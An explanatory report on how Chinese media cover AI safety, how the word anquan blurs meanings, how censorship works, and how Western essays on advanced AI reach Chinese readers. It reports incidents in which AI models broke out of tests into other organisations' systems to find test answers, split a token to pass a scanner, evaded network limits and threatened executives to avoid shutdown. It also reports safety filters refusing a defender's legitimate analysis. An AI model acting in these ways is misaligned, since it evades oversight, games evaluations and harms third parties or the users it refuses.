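# Public and Media Coverage of AI Safety in China and What It Shows About Public Support

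## What counts as AI safety coverage in China, and who produces it?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Chinese media write about it often, and under that heading they report on fraud with cloned faces, illegal content from chatbots and, since the summer of 2026, AI agents that broke out of tests at an American company. Some also follow the Western debate about whether people could lose control of advanced AI altogether. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, studied mainland media coverage of four essays from this debate and found that most of it took the warnings seriously.

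China ranks near the top in surveys of optimism about AI. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

These two findings don't strictly conflict, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want tight rules for it. But anyone who read only the articles would probably guess the survey results wrong, partly because "AI safety coverage" is a much less definite category in Chinese than the English term suggests.

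### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, as in safety from accidents, and security, as in national security or cybersecurity. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that this blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" often refers to in English with much broader concerns, from the cybersecurity of AI models to the control of politically sensitive content. Context sometimes clarifies the meaning. For years senior leaders had called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and sovereign control. In July 2024 the party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan reads this as a reference to large-scale dangers to the public because it appeared near provisions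 on food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety. Official commentaries over the following weeks differed in focus. One named employment, privacy and international relations, while an op-ed in People's Daily called for research on the safety of large models.

Regulators have since listed what they count as AI safety risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that two bodies under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued in September 2025. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including "information content" that the party objects to, flaws that spread through open-source models, job losses, help with nuclear or biological weapons, and loss of human control over advanced AI.

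A researcher who counts Chinese articles on "AI safety" with a definition that wide will combine largely unrelated topics. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), for example, is about content control. It reports that the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts in a campaign against AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms minors. Those figures cover only the campaign's second phase. The first, which began in April, had cleared over 6 million items and dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026).

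Crime stories look similar, but they identify a person as the culprit. In Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026), a man called Ma used AI to make a video of the glass-bottom bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing while people fled, and the police took criminal measures against him. The danger came from how Ma used the AI, which did what he wanted.

Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer correct or stop. In a People's Daily commentary, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering the thoroughbred that is AI"), Meng (2026) uses the term for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

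Reports rarely cover data security on its own. For example, CCTV News' *面对AI"越界" 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("How can countries together hold the line against AI overstepping?"), a longer report on that same incident, also describes a case in Australia, where an OpenAI agent entered a government health insurance statistics portal without authorisation and reached non-public files. Liu Dian, a researcher from Fudan University, then warns that government websites hold large amounts of citizens' information. If the report had to go in a single category, two careful people could easily disagree about whether it should be leaked data or runaway AI.

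Newspapers themselves use *anquan* ("safety" or "security") for different kinds of risk. People's Daily's *人工智能学会"使坏"，我们怎么办* (2026) ("AI has learned to misbehave, what do we do?") classes face-swap fraud, addictive algorithms and plausible but false chatbot answers as *anquan* hazards. A month earlier, the newspaper's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) used the same word for national security and called AI a key variable in it.

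The term "AI safety" has also broadened over time. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning on AI overstepping"), Hu Naying, a specialist at a state research institute, writes that safety discussions used to centre on users tricking models into harmful output, and that the risk now extends to what models do on their own. If the number of "AI safety" articles rises from one year to the next, some of the increase may come from this broader meaning. The count is informative only after someone has read the articles and sorted them by the harm they describe.

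### Who owns, edits and reads what

Ownership is the usual way to sort Chinese media, but it has limits. The Communist Party or the government owns the state media and chooses their leaders. People's Daily is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, Xinhua is the state news agency, and CCTV is the state broadcaster. Officials, scholars and company managers follow these outlets for signs of where policy is heading. The Paper, based in Shanghai, is also state-owned, but its style is closer to that of a commercial news site.

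Commercial outlets depend on market revenue and operate under state rules. Sina Finance and Wall Street News (华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news and data provider) have their own editors and write largely for investors and businesspeople. Huxiu is similar, but writes for readers interested in technology companies.

AI safety coverage also comes from self-media (*zimeiti*, 自媒体), accounts that individuals or small firms run on platforms such as WeChat. The two that matter most for AI are AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心). Each has millions of followers, and Duff rates their articles on the four essays among the best. Self-media overlap with the commercial press, though. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) classifies Synced as a media outlet, and by now it probably resembles one more than it does a blogger.

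Texts also move between the layers, which makes them even harder to sort. People's Daily published Meng's commentary on August 6, 2026. Before 7:30 that morning, it was also on Xinhua's website and on East Money, a finance portal, which ran it as People's Daily's *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026). A search would therefore return several copies of one article. Texts also move up from self-media to commercial sites. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI?") began as a post on a WeChat account. The hostile piece argues that lobby groups and AI companies fund both public fear of AI and public enthusiasm for it, and turn both into money and influence. A commercial site's name on an article is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it, and not all self-media share AI Era's sympathy for Western warnings.

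Most people see this coverage on a few platforms, where users and accounts write the posts and the company that runs the platform decides which ones stay up and how widely they spread. Tencent owns WeChat, which had over 1.2 billion monthly users in China in 2020 and around 8.5 million public accounts, as Mao and Shi-Kupfer report. Its readers come from every age group. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site owned by a listed company of the same name, is smaller, with 220 million registered users in 2019. They were mostly technology professionals, computer science students and other highly educated people, and more of them were men than women.

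WeChat and Zhihu differ in who writes about AI ethics. Mao and Shi-Kupfer sorted 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts on the subject, all from before 2021, by type of author. Researchers wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles, and members of the general public wrote 6.3%. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3% of the posts, but that category included everyone who was anonymous or unverified, and on Zhihu that must include a fair number of engineers.

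AI safety coverage also appears on Weibo, Bilibili and Douyin. Weibo is a microblog that grew out of the web portal Sina, and news stories become national arguments through its list of trending topics. Bilibili, a listed company, runs a video site with a young audience. In a widely shared 2020 video on the site, a Tsinghua journalism student asked two AI researchers about the ethics of their work. Douyin is ByteDance's short-video app, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Recommendation algorithms determine its feed, and it probably reaches many people who would never read a long article about superintelligence.

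### How control works

The Chinese authorities control online media before anything is published. A draft regulation of July 2026, Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), sets out how they want the system to run and would revise rules that date from 2000. Every internet information service would need approval from the telecoms authorities, and services in fields such as news, publishing and video would first have to obtain any licence the law requires from the department in charge. Staff would have to keep to the correct political direction and the correct guidance of public opinion, and those who work on online news would also need a qualification, with training and assessment.

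Propaganda guidance concerns the position that published material takes, and much of it is done openly. Mao and Shi-Kupfer note that the government's 2017 plan for AI development listed guiding public opinion among its key tasks. They add that hired commentators covertly steer online discussion.

The state leaves most of the daily work of moderating content to the platforms by making them answerable for what users post. In CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the law professor Wang Limei explains that the draft gives platforms substantive duties for their content, so they cannot just clean up afterwards and claim exemption. In the 2026 campaign against AI misuse, regulators likewise pressed the companies, and Weibo, Zhihu, Bilibili and Douyin strengthened their detection systems. Agencies that manage content creators have had their own rules since September 1, 2026. According to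 Zheng's *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (2026), these prohibit "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information". The phrase does not appear to have been written with AI in mind, but it could make a cautious account hesitate to post a round-up of self-driving accidents.

Platforms also delete posts. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how software scans posts and blocks or flags them, while human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and not a neutral observer, but his account fits what the regulator reports about platforms. Some of the deleted posts are about AI. The Star reports that crashes involving autonomous driving have drawn wide attention online, but that posts about them then disappeared. Users can face penalties too. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content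 in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) includes the case of a man in Yangzhou who, according to the police, made up a story about an autonomous vehicle hitting a sanitation worker.

The last part of the system is self-censorship. People who know the risks leave things out or switch to puns and coded words, and an editor can drop a paragraph without being told to. This is hard to study because outsiders can't tell from a missing paragraph whether an official, a platform or the author removed it.

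None of this is a ban on discussing AI risk. The stated targets of the 2026 campaign were falsehoods, impersonation and harm to minors. Public criticism also sometimes gets results. In 2018 users attacked the AI company Megvii over a demonstration video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in class, and the Ministry of Education later announced that it would regulate AI in schools.

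### Coverage, reception, opinion and support

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. The next day AI Era posted a summary on WeChat, calling him "gentle and elegant". The summary is coverage that can be studied for its emphasis, omissions and tone, which reflect choices by a small editorial team.

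Zhihu threads about the essay then drew nearly 280,000 views, by Duff's count. Views, comments and reposts are part of a work's reception, meaning how editors, commentators and readers respond to it. A view means that somebody opened a page, but that person may have been counted before or disliked what they read. Even if each view came from a different person, the viewers would be fewer than one in 3,000 of the 1.05 billion internet users Law gives for China in 2023.

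Suppose one of those readers, a programmer in Chengdu, finishes the thread thinking that AI might really slip out of human control. Her aunt, who has never heard of Amodei and finds chatbots handy, also has an opinion about AI. A study of what people in China think must be as likely to include the aunt as the niece, but Zhihu view counts leave the aunt out.

Public support is narrower than opinion, because it is the share of the population that favours a stated safety measure, ideally after being told its drawbacks. The programmer can share Amodei's fears and still reject the American controls on chip exports to China that he prominently advocates. It would be fairer to ask her whether every company, including Chinese ones, should have to pass independent tests before releasing its most powerful models, even if new services then arrive months late. She might say yes, or she might say that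 China cannot accept the delay. Her aunt, who isn't worried about AI, might be in favour just because she thinks somebody ought to check the models.

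## How do Chinese state media present the risks of AI?

State media in China usually put the benefits of AI first and treat its risks as a job for the government. President Xi Jinping followed the same order in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. He made four recommendations to other countries. The first was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity", because AI is a new engine of growth for the world economy. The second dealt with risk and called mostly for administrative measures, including laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Later in the speech, he said China was improving its own rules so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

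State media repeated the message over the following days. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) said Xi had reflected deeply on AI's opportunities and governance challenges and had offered Chinese solutions for both. In a feature on the conference, Xinhua (2026) reported more than 4,400 exhibits and over 200 companies that build robots and other embodied AI. Two years earlier, the conference had shown 25 humanoid robots. The feature's first subheading calls AI the new engine of world growth.

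### Growth, waste and retraining

Xinhua was already using the engine metaphor in October 2024, before the speech, according to *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025). One risk that People's Daily did raise in 2025 was that local governments would waste money on AI. That July, Xi asked officials whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric cars. People's Daily printed the question on August 4, and in a commentary it urged localities to take different paths and cited Zhejiang as a model. The newspaper was criticizing how officials pursue growth, while assuming that AI will bring growth.

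State media mostly treat job loss as a matter of retraining. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) gives several examples from People's Daily. In July 2026 the newspaper carried calls for a system of "lifelong learning". Its series on stabilising employment presented data labelling, AI video production, industrial robot training and "vibe-coding" (writing software by telling an AI what to do) as exciting new work. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference expresses a little more concern. It mentions the harm AI could do to employment and the rights and dignity of workers, but it too recommends education and skills training.

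Many of the Chinese economists Farquharson covers doubt that there is enough money for so much retraining, or that the new jobs will come in time. In October the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about the pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries, so the government now sounds more worried about jobs than its newspapers do.

### How loss of control entered official language

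Near the end of his speech, Xi used the word *shikong* (loss of control). Xinhua released the Chinese text the same day, and People's Daily's overseas edition printed it on July 18. In a fairly literal translation, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more it needs the right direction, precisely judged regulation and timely improvements to "measures to prevent loss of control" (防范失控的措施). The official English version reads "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Earlier, in his second recommendation, he said that AI must always remain under human control.

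*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes both passages and introduces them as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, compiled the quotations to show that China wants to cooperate. The Chinese text supports a more modest reading. Xi didn't explain how people might lose control of AI, or how likely he thought it was. MIRI also cut the clauses about direction and regulation, which makes loss of control look like the whole point of the sentence when it was the last of three points. Its other quotation stops just before Xi urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI. He was almost certainly referring to American export controls.

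Chinese officials had used similar language for three years, often in speeches abroad. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. The regulators' 2025 framework also listed loss of control as a risk. The 2026 update warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

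The main change in July 2026 was that President Xi himself used the word *shikong*. An editor at a state newspaper who writes about it can now quote him, which probably makes the subject much safer to cover. The chair's statement was more cautious. It repeats Xi's line about human control and asks the world's leading AI companies to fit their models with "necessary guardrails", but it doesn't use the word *shikong*.

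### Geoffrey Hinton in Shanghai

A year after Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, state media were still quoting his remarks. Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is one of the best-known people to warn about losing control of AI. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong, 2026) cites his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely. The article appeared on July 24, 2026 on the website of Qiushi, the party's leading theoretical journal.

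Zhong treats the question as a real debate, citing Hinton's estimate and Elon Musk's warnings, but also Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with Hinton and writes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk.

After that, the article becomes a defence of Chinese policy. Zhong argues that refusing to develop AI is out of the question, that the European Union regulates too strictly for innovation, and that the United States leaves AI to the market and cares little about safety. Zhong uses this criticism of the United States to explain the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier. Zhong's remedy is Xi's four recommendations, and the article takes a sentence about prudent companies and guardrails almost word for word from the chair's statement.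 It reports Hinton's number but leaves out what he would like governments to do.

An article from 2026 is poor evidence of how newspapers covered Hinton's visit to Shanghai at the time. Still, a party outlet printed an alarming estimate from a foreign scientist and largely agreed with it. It is harder to say whether the outlet would have done so without an American accident to explain.

### The American break-ins

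OpenAI disclosed that accident on July 21, 2026, four days after Xi's speech. The company had switched off some of its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could attack computer systems. The models got online through an unknown software flaw and chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have the test answers.

The first Xinhua analysis, on July 23, was headlined *新闻分析丨美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场”* ("American AI test out of control: how a Chinese model came to the rescue"). Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Xinhua presented this as evidence of both the unknown risks of advanced AI and the special strengths of Chinese models. Three days later, Xinhua published an essay that used the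 same episode to argue that no single technical route should set the standards and that countries should govern AI together. The essay also used Xi's phrase about AI as a "trusted tool" for humanity.

The commercial outlet Wall Street News also chose the patriotic angle, so propaganda instructions alone don't explain it. The rescue really happened, and it made a good story. Long's article for the outlet, *震惊硅谷！OpenAI模型“失控越狱”* ("Silicon Valley stunned: OpenAI model escapes"), repeated an online joke that anyone OpenAI attacks has to use a Chinese model because Claude won't help.

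Other outlets were calmer. In CCTV News' *OpenAI承认其模型失控* (2026) ("OpenAI admits its model got out of control"), the digital economist Liu Xingliang compared the AI to a clever, determined employee who looks for another way when the normal one is blocked. He thought it was getting better at its work without becoming more conscious. He wanted tougher testing before release, and he praised OpenAI and Hugging Face for investigating and disclosing the incident together. China Newsweek's *巨头慌了* (2026) ("The giants are panicking") quoted Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, who said the case showed that people overestimate the risk of losing control, but thought AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, had made safety harder. The magazine also gave more technical detail than most of the commentaries, describing a test in which an OpenAI model split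 an access token in two to get it past a scanner.

Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Xinhua covered this from San Francisco in a plain news item, *美公司披露3起AI模型在测试中入侵真实系统事件* ("US company discloses three incidents of AI models breaking into real systems during tests") (Wu, 2026). The story became much more sensational as it was reposted. By August 1 the newspaper Huaxia Times had put it on Weibo with the hashtag "American AI out of control again", and the portal Sina carried that post as *美又一AI模型入侵外部系统* ("Another American AI model breaks into outside systems") (2026).

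Legal Daily's *OpenAI模型失控敲响网络安全警钟* (2026) ("OpenAI's loss of control sounds the alarm for cybersecurity") cited experts who said that no country had rules for AI agents that escape and attack on their own, and that legislation was urgent. On August 5 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, issued a safety notice, which CCTV News published as *警惕AI“自作主张”！* (2026) ("Beware of AI acting on its own!"). The notice describes closed AI models as black boxes and warns of disaster if such attacks spread to government, finance or energy. However, its advice is for individual users and would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. It tells users to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, keep their bank card numbers private and rely on official announcements for news about policy and public safety.

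On August 8, Xinhua asked in a headline why American models kept "crossing the line" (*yuejie*, 越界), and People's Daily's website ran the analysis the same day. By then Meta had confirmed a break-in too. The article is careful with the facts. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models and found 19 actions clearly beyond what the tests allowed, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It also includes the institute's caveat that researchers had deliberately given the models internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. Xinhua's reporter describes the OpenAI incident as *shikong* ("out of control"), but the article later includes an objection from Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher, who says the models didn't get out of control by themselves because people had turned the guardrails off.

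The next part of the analysis suggests that the companies might have disclosed the incidents as a form of advertising. Nearly all the support it cites for this comes from the West. A computer scientist at Imperial College London says that a warning about a model's hacking skills also promotes the model. The analysis also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" earlier in the year. So the suspicion of American AI companies in Chinese media partly repeats what those companies have said about each other.

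By October, coverage had turned to international rules. Science and Technology Daily's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) ("Loss-of-control incidents are frequent: does AI need to slow down?") followed OpenAI's announcement that it had paused training its newest model after an agent got around network restrictions. Chinese diplomats had dismissed the headline's question two weeks before the article appeared. On October 13, People's Daily's overseas edition reported on AI as a central topic of the UN General Assembly, under a headline about the international community exploring "guardrails".

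All of the companies in these stories are American. A Chinese editor takes little risk in reporting that they lost control of their models, but might cover an accident at a Chinese company very differently.

### Why American warnings meet with doubt

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published another essay, in which he called for the leading developers to slow down together, or "worldwide pacing of the frontier". Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made similar appeals that weekend. The Chinese foreign ministry replied at a press conference on Monday. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quoted the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, and mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, but didn't mention why he wanted to slow down. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*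 (Castillo and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report on the same press conference, included Amodei's prediction that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

Some of the suspicion is understandable. In the same essay, Amodei asked the United States to stay ahead of China by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to it. A day later, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". From these two statements alone, someone in Beijing could conclude that Americans mainly wanted China to slow down.

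The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which the Straits Times reprinted, also attributes this scepticism to trust that the state could control a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. According to a summary of the article by ZN.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, many in China find it almost unthinkable that the party could lose control of a technology. The party has controlled the internet, and during the pandemic it locked down cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people. Afra Wang, a journalist in Silicon Valley, asks how anyone could convince a party with such power over the physical world that something inside a computer is frightening. Another interviewee, Jie Cai, says that most people in the Chinese industry ignore the warnings.

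The July incident weakens the case for trusting an off switch, because the models had reached another company's servers before anyone stopped them. The interviews are also weak evidence of what the public thinks, since Wang describes the party's thinking and Cai talks about colleagues and acquaintances.

Chinese officials also have fears about AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) summarises an essay that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published on September 13. His main concern is that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability. Cyberattacks that harvest sensitive data come second, and human extinction doesn't come up.

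The rejection of Amodei's plan was partly about who would set the terms. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the technology analyst Lian Jye Su says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a matter of sovereignty. China released its updated risk framework around the same time. Anyone who sorts Chinese articles by tone should therefore record attitudes to the risk separately from attitudes to the Americans who warn of it. Zhong's article in Qiushi, for example, would count as sympathetic to the concern about risk but hostile to the Americans.

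### Which Chinese sceptics get published

Doubts about AI also come from inside China, and Fu collected a large number for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Many are about money. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said provinces didn't all need to build the same things and warned of overcapacity and bad debts. Other critics think companies oversell the technology. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, called large models overhyped and still far from being real production tools. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, pointed out that heavy investment in AI hadn't made the whole economy more productive.

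State media also publish criticism on behalf of workers. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that technological progress doesn't trickle down to employment. In July 2025, Qiushi published a call by Li Tao of Beijing Normal University for an "employment-first" strategy with better unemployment insurance and pensions. The most prominent voice on safety is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua. In June 2025, he spoke of "existential risks" and described a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down.

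Nearly all of these people are professors, officials or company heads, and most of them want the state to direct AI better. Fu's collection also makes the mainland press look somewhat more open than it is. Two of the complaints about wasteful local governments appeared in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, and a Stanford economist made his in the Chinese service of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Critics of the state's own use of technology face much more trouble. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that state media attacked one such critic, called Lao, and that reprisals like these have made criticism increasingly rare.

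### A poll as a message

On September 6, 2026, about a month after the run of American break-ins, Xinhua's English service posted *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a video with a short caption. Its only statistic is that 69% of Chinese people see more benefit than risk in AI, which it attributes to "a recent survey". This is probably the KPMG survey, but viewers can't look up the question or find out who answered it from that description.

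Xinhua then suggests that people are so optimistic because AI is useful in everyday life, legal safeguards have become stronger, and Chinese society is used to rapid change. It hedges by saying these "could all be part of the answer", but the second reason credits the government with the optimism. The 69% figure can't support that reason, since someone may think AI does more good than harm because it helps with homework, without knowing what the law says about it.

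The video was in English and came from Xinhua's global service, so it was probably meant for foreigners. It presents the Chinese public as content with AI and credits Chinese regulation for part of this. It provides no evidence of public opinion beyond the survey, and citing both would count the same respondents twice.

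## How far do long essays on advanced AI travel in China, and in what tone?

A Western essay about advanced AI can reach Chinese readers within a day, usually through a WeChat account or a financial news site. The most popular have probably reached around a million readers each, which is a large audience for texts of this length but a very small share of China's more than one billion internet users. Most Chinese articles about these essays are serious in tone, and few say whether the essay is right.

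The main evidence comes from research Duff did during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and published in May 2026 in the online magazine AI Frontiers. It covers 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays that predict superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years.

### Four essays and 61 sources

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. In "Superintelligence Strategy", the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from developing superintelligence. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), presents a hypothetical timeline of a race between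 the United States and China that ends either with AI wiping out humanity or with a small American committee controlling the AI. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" surveys the main risks from powerful AI and possible defences. It runs to 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*.

Duff found very different amounts of coverage for the four:

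| Essay | Published | Chinese articles | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | June 2024 | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | March 2025 | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | April 2025 | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | January 2026 | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Duff sees a rise in coverage over time and suggests that highly advanced AI is becoming a bigger subject in China, perhaps partly because of the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. The dates support this only weakly, since "Superintelligence Strategy" also came out after DeepSeek's success, a month before "AI 2027", and got less than a third as much coverage. The form of the essays may explain more. "AI 2027" tells a story with dates in it, which is easy to turn into a headline, while "Superintelligence Strategy" is a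 policy paper about deterrence between states. Duff also thinks the policy paper's subject was more sensitive and less interesting to Chinese readers. Four essays are too few to establish a trend.

Some of the coverage also had little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of articles about a year after it came out, because the hedge fund Aschenbrenner had started was attracting attention for its returns. Readers of those articles may have wanted to know how he made his money.

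The readership estimates are rough. Most of the 61 sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Twenty articles within that range could total anywhere from 20,000 to 2 million views, so a total of over a million for one essay depends mostly on a few big articles and discussion threads. The biggest are also the hardest to measure, because WeChat has long displayed any count above 100,000 as "100,000+".

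Duff found only two state-affiliated organisations that covered or discussed the four essays. The Paper covered "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". The financial press gave the essays much more attention, with extensive coverage of all four in Sina Finance, Wall Street News, the business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald and Xueqiu, a social network for investors. Many of their readers presumably wanted to know how AI would affect the companies they had invested in.

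AI Era and Synced also reached readers beyond WeChat, because other sites regularly reprint their articles. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, where threads about "AI 2027" had nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay had about 80,000 more.

### The first days of "AI 2027"

A year earlier, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) had described a much less impressive reception. It mainly covers April 4 to 7, 2025, right after the scenario's release, and describes nine items: an AI Era article, a Zhihu thread, two Bilibili videos, and one post each on Weibo, Tencent News, a site for software developers and two personal websites.

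The study gives view counts for four of its nine items, and the Zhihu thread, with 155,480 views, accounts for more than 99% of the total. A video that walked viewers through the "AI 2027" scenario had 105 views, as did the only full Chinese translation, which someone had made with Google's Gemini. A post that called "AI 2027" a science fiction article had 24 views after two weeks. The post on Tencent News, which has no view count in the study, had one like and one comment.

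The study concludes that audience engagement was consistently low, but it has no readership figures for the AI Era article, which probably had the largest audience. AI Era, a self-media account, published the article on WeChat less than a day after "AI 2027" came out. Sina Finance then carried it, followed by The Paper. The Paper is state-owned, but at least in this case, its coverage of the scenario was a reprint of a self-media article.

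The article's headline said that the doomsday timeline had arrived and that humans would become NPCs, the scripted background characters in video games. The text was calmer. It summarised an edited version of the scenario that left out the storyline about China, and ended with critics who found the scenario unscientific or unrealistic. It also described some of the team's views as quite extreme and mentioned that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70%.

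The headline gives the length of "AI 2027" as 76 pages, but the document has 71. Several other Chinese texts repeat the wrong number, including a post on one of the small personal websites. Some of the writers were probably working from each other's summaries, although the Chinese texts often linked to the original. If twenty articles cover an essay, considerably fewer than twenty of their writers may have read it.

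### What Zhihu users made of it

Few viewers of the Zhihu thread answered its question about what people thought of the predictions. At least 36 users did, or about one for every 4,300 views.

The answers were mixed. Two users dismissed the scenario as semi-science fiction and suspected that it might really be meant to influence American policy. Another took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had turned out well, but still criticised it. A user called Hu Yiming accepted that AI might progress quickly, but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard it is to get AI to pursue the goals people intend (alignment). He also warned against developing the most advanced AI behind closed doors. Zhang Shengwu thought that political instability and human behaviour could upset the timeline in ways the scenario didn't fully capture.

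Many users also complained that the scenario was biased against China. In it, Chinese spies steal an American model and China's AI company is always behind. Hu objected to this framing, especially on semiconductor controls. Another user said that 28% of OpenAI's people were Chinese immigrants and asked why its former employees hated China. Some users called for a tougher line on the United States or for reunification with Taiwan.

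Like Zhong in Qiushi, Hu took the risk seriously but rejected the American politics, so Hu's answer was partly for the essay and partly against it.

### Why the two studies differ

One study found mostly tiny audiences, and the other estimated more than a million readers for the same scenario. They can both be right.

The 2025 study covered a few days, while Duff could include articles published over the following year. The extra time probably mattered more for articles than for the Zhihu discussion. If Duff's total of nearly 200,000 views includes the same thread, more than three-quarters of them came before the 2025 study's count.

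The samples also differ. The 2025 study was a search for anything in the first few days, and it turned up blogs that hardly anyone read. Of the four items with view counts, three had fewer than 1,000 views, below the range Duff gives for most of his sources. Duff's collection has more of the large accounts and financial sites, where most of the readers are.

The two studies also measured different things. The earlier study examined likes, comments and what users wrote, so it found disagreement. Duff added up views and classified the position of each source. An article with 90,000 views and three comments looks like a success by Duff's measure but nearly a failure by the earlier study's.

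AI Era's article probably had at least 100,000 readers on its three platforms, since the account has millions of followers. That alone would suggest more interest than the first study reported, though the study's evidence about small blogs and individual reactions would still hold. Duff's total is the better estimate of how many people came across "AI 2027", but the first study is more useful for understanding what some of them thought.

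### Neutral and sympathetic

Duff classified 85% of the 61 sources (about 52) as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. The same passage describes the overwhelming pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". Both descriptions may be accurate, but they are about different things, and neither means that the sources agreed with the essay.

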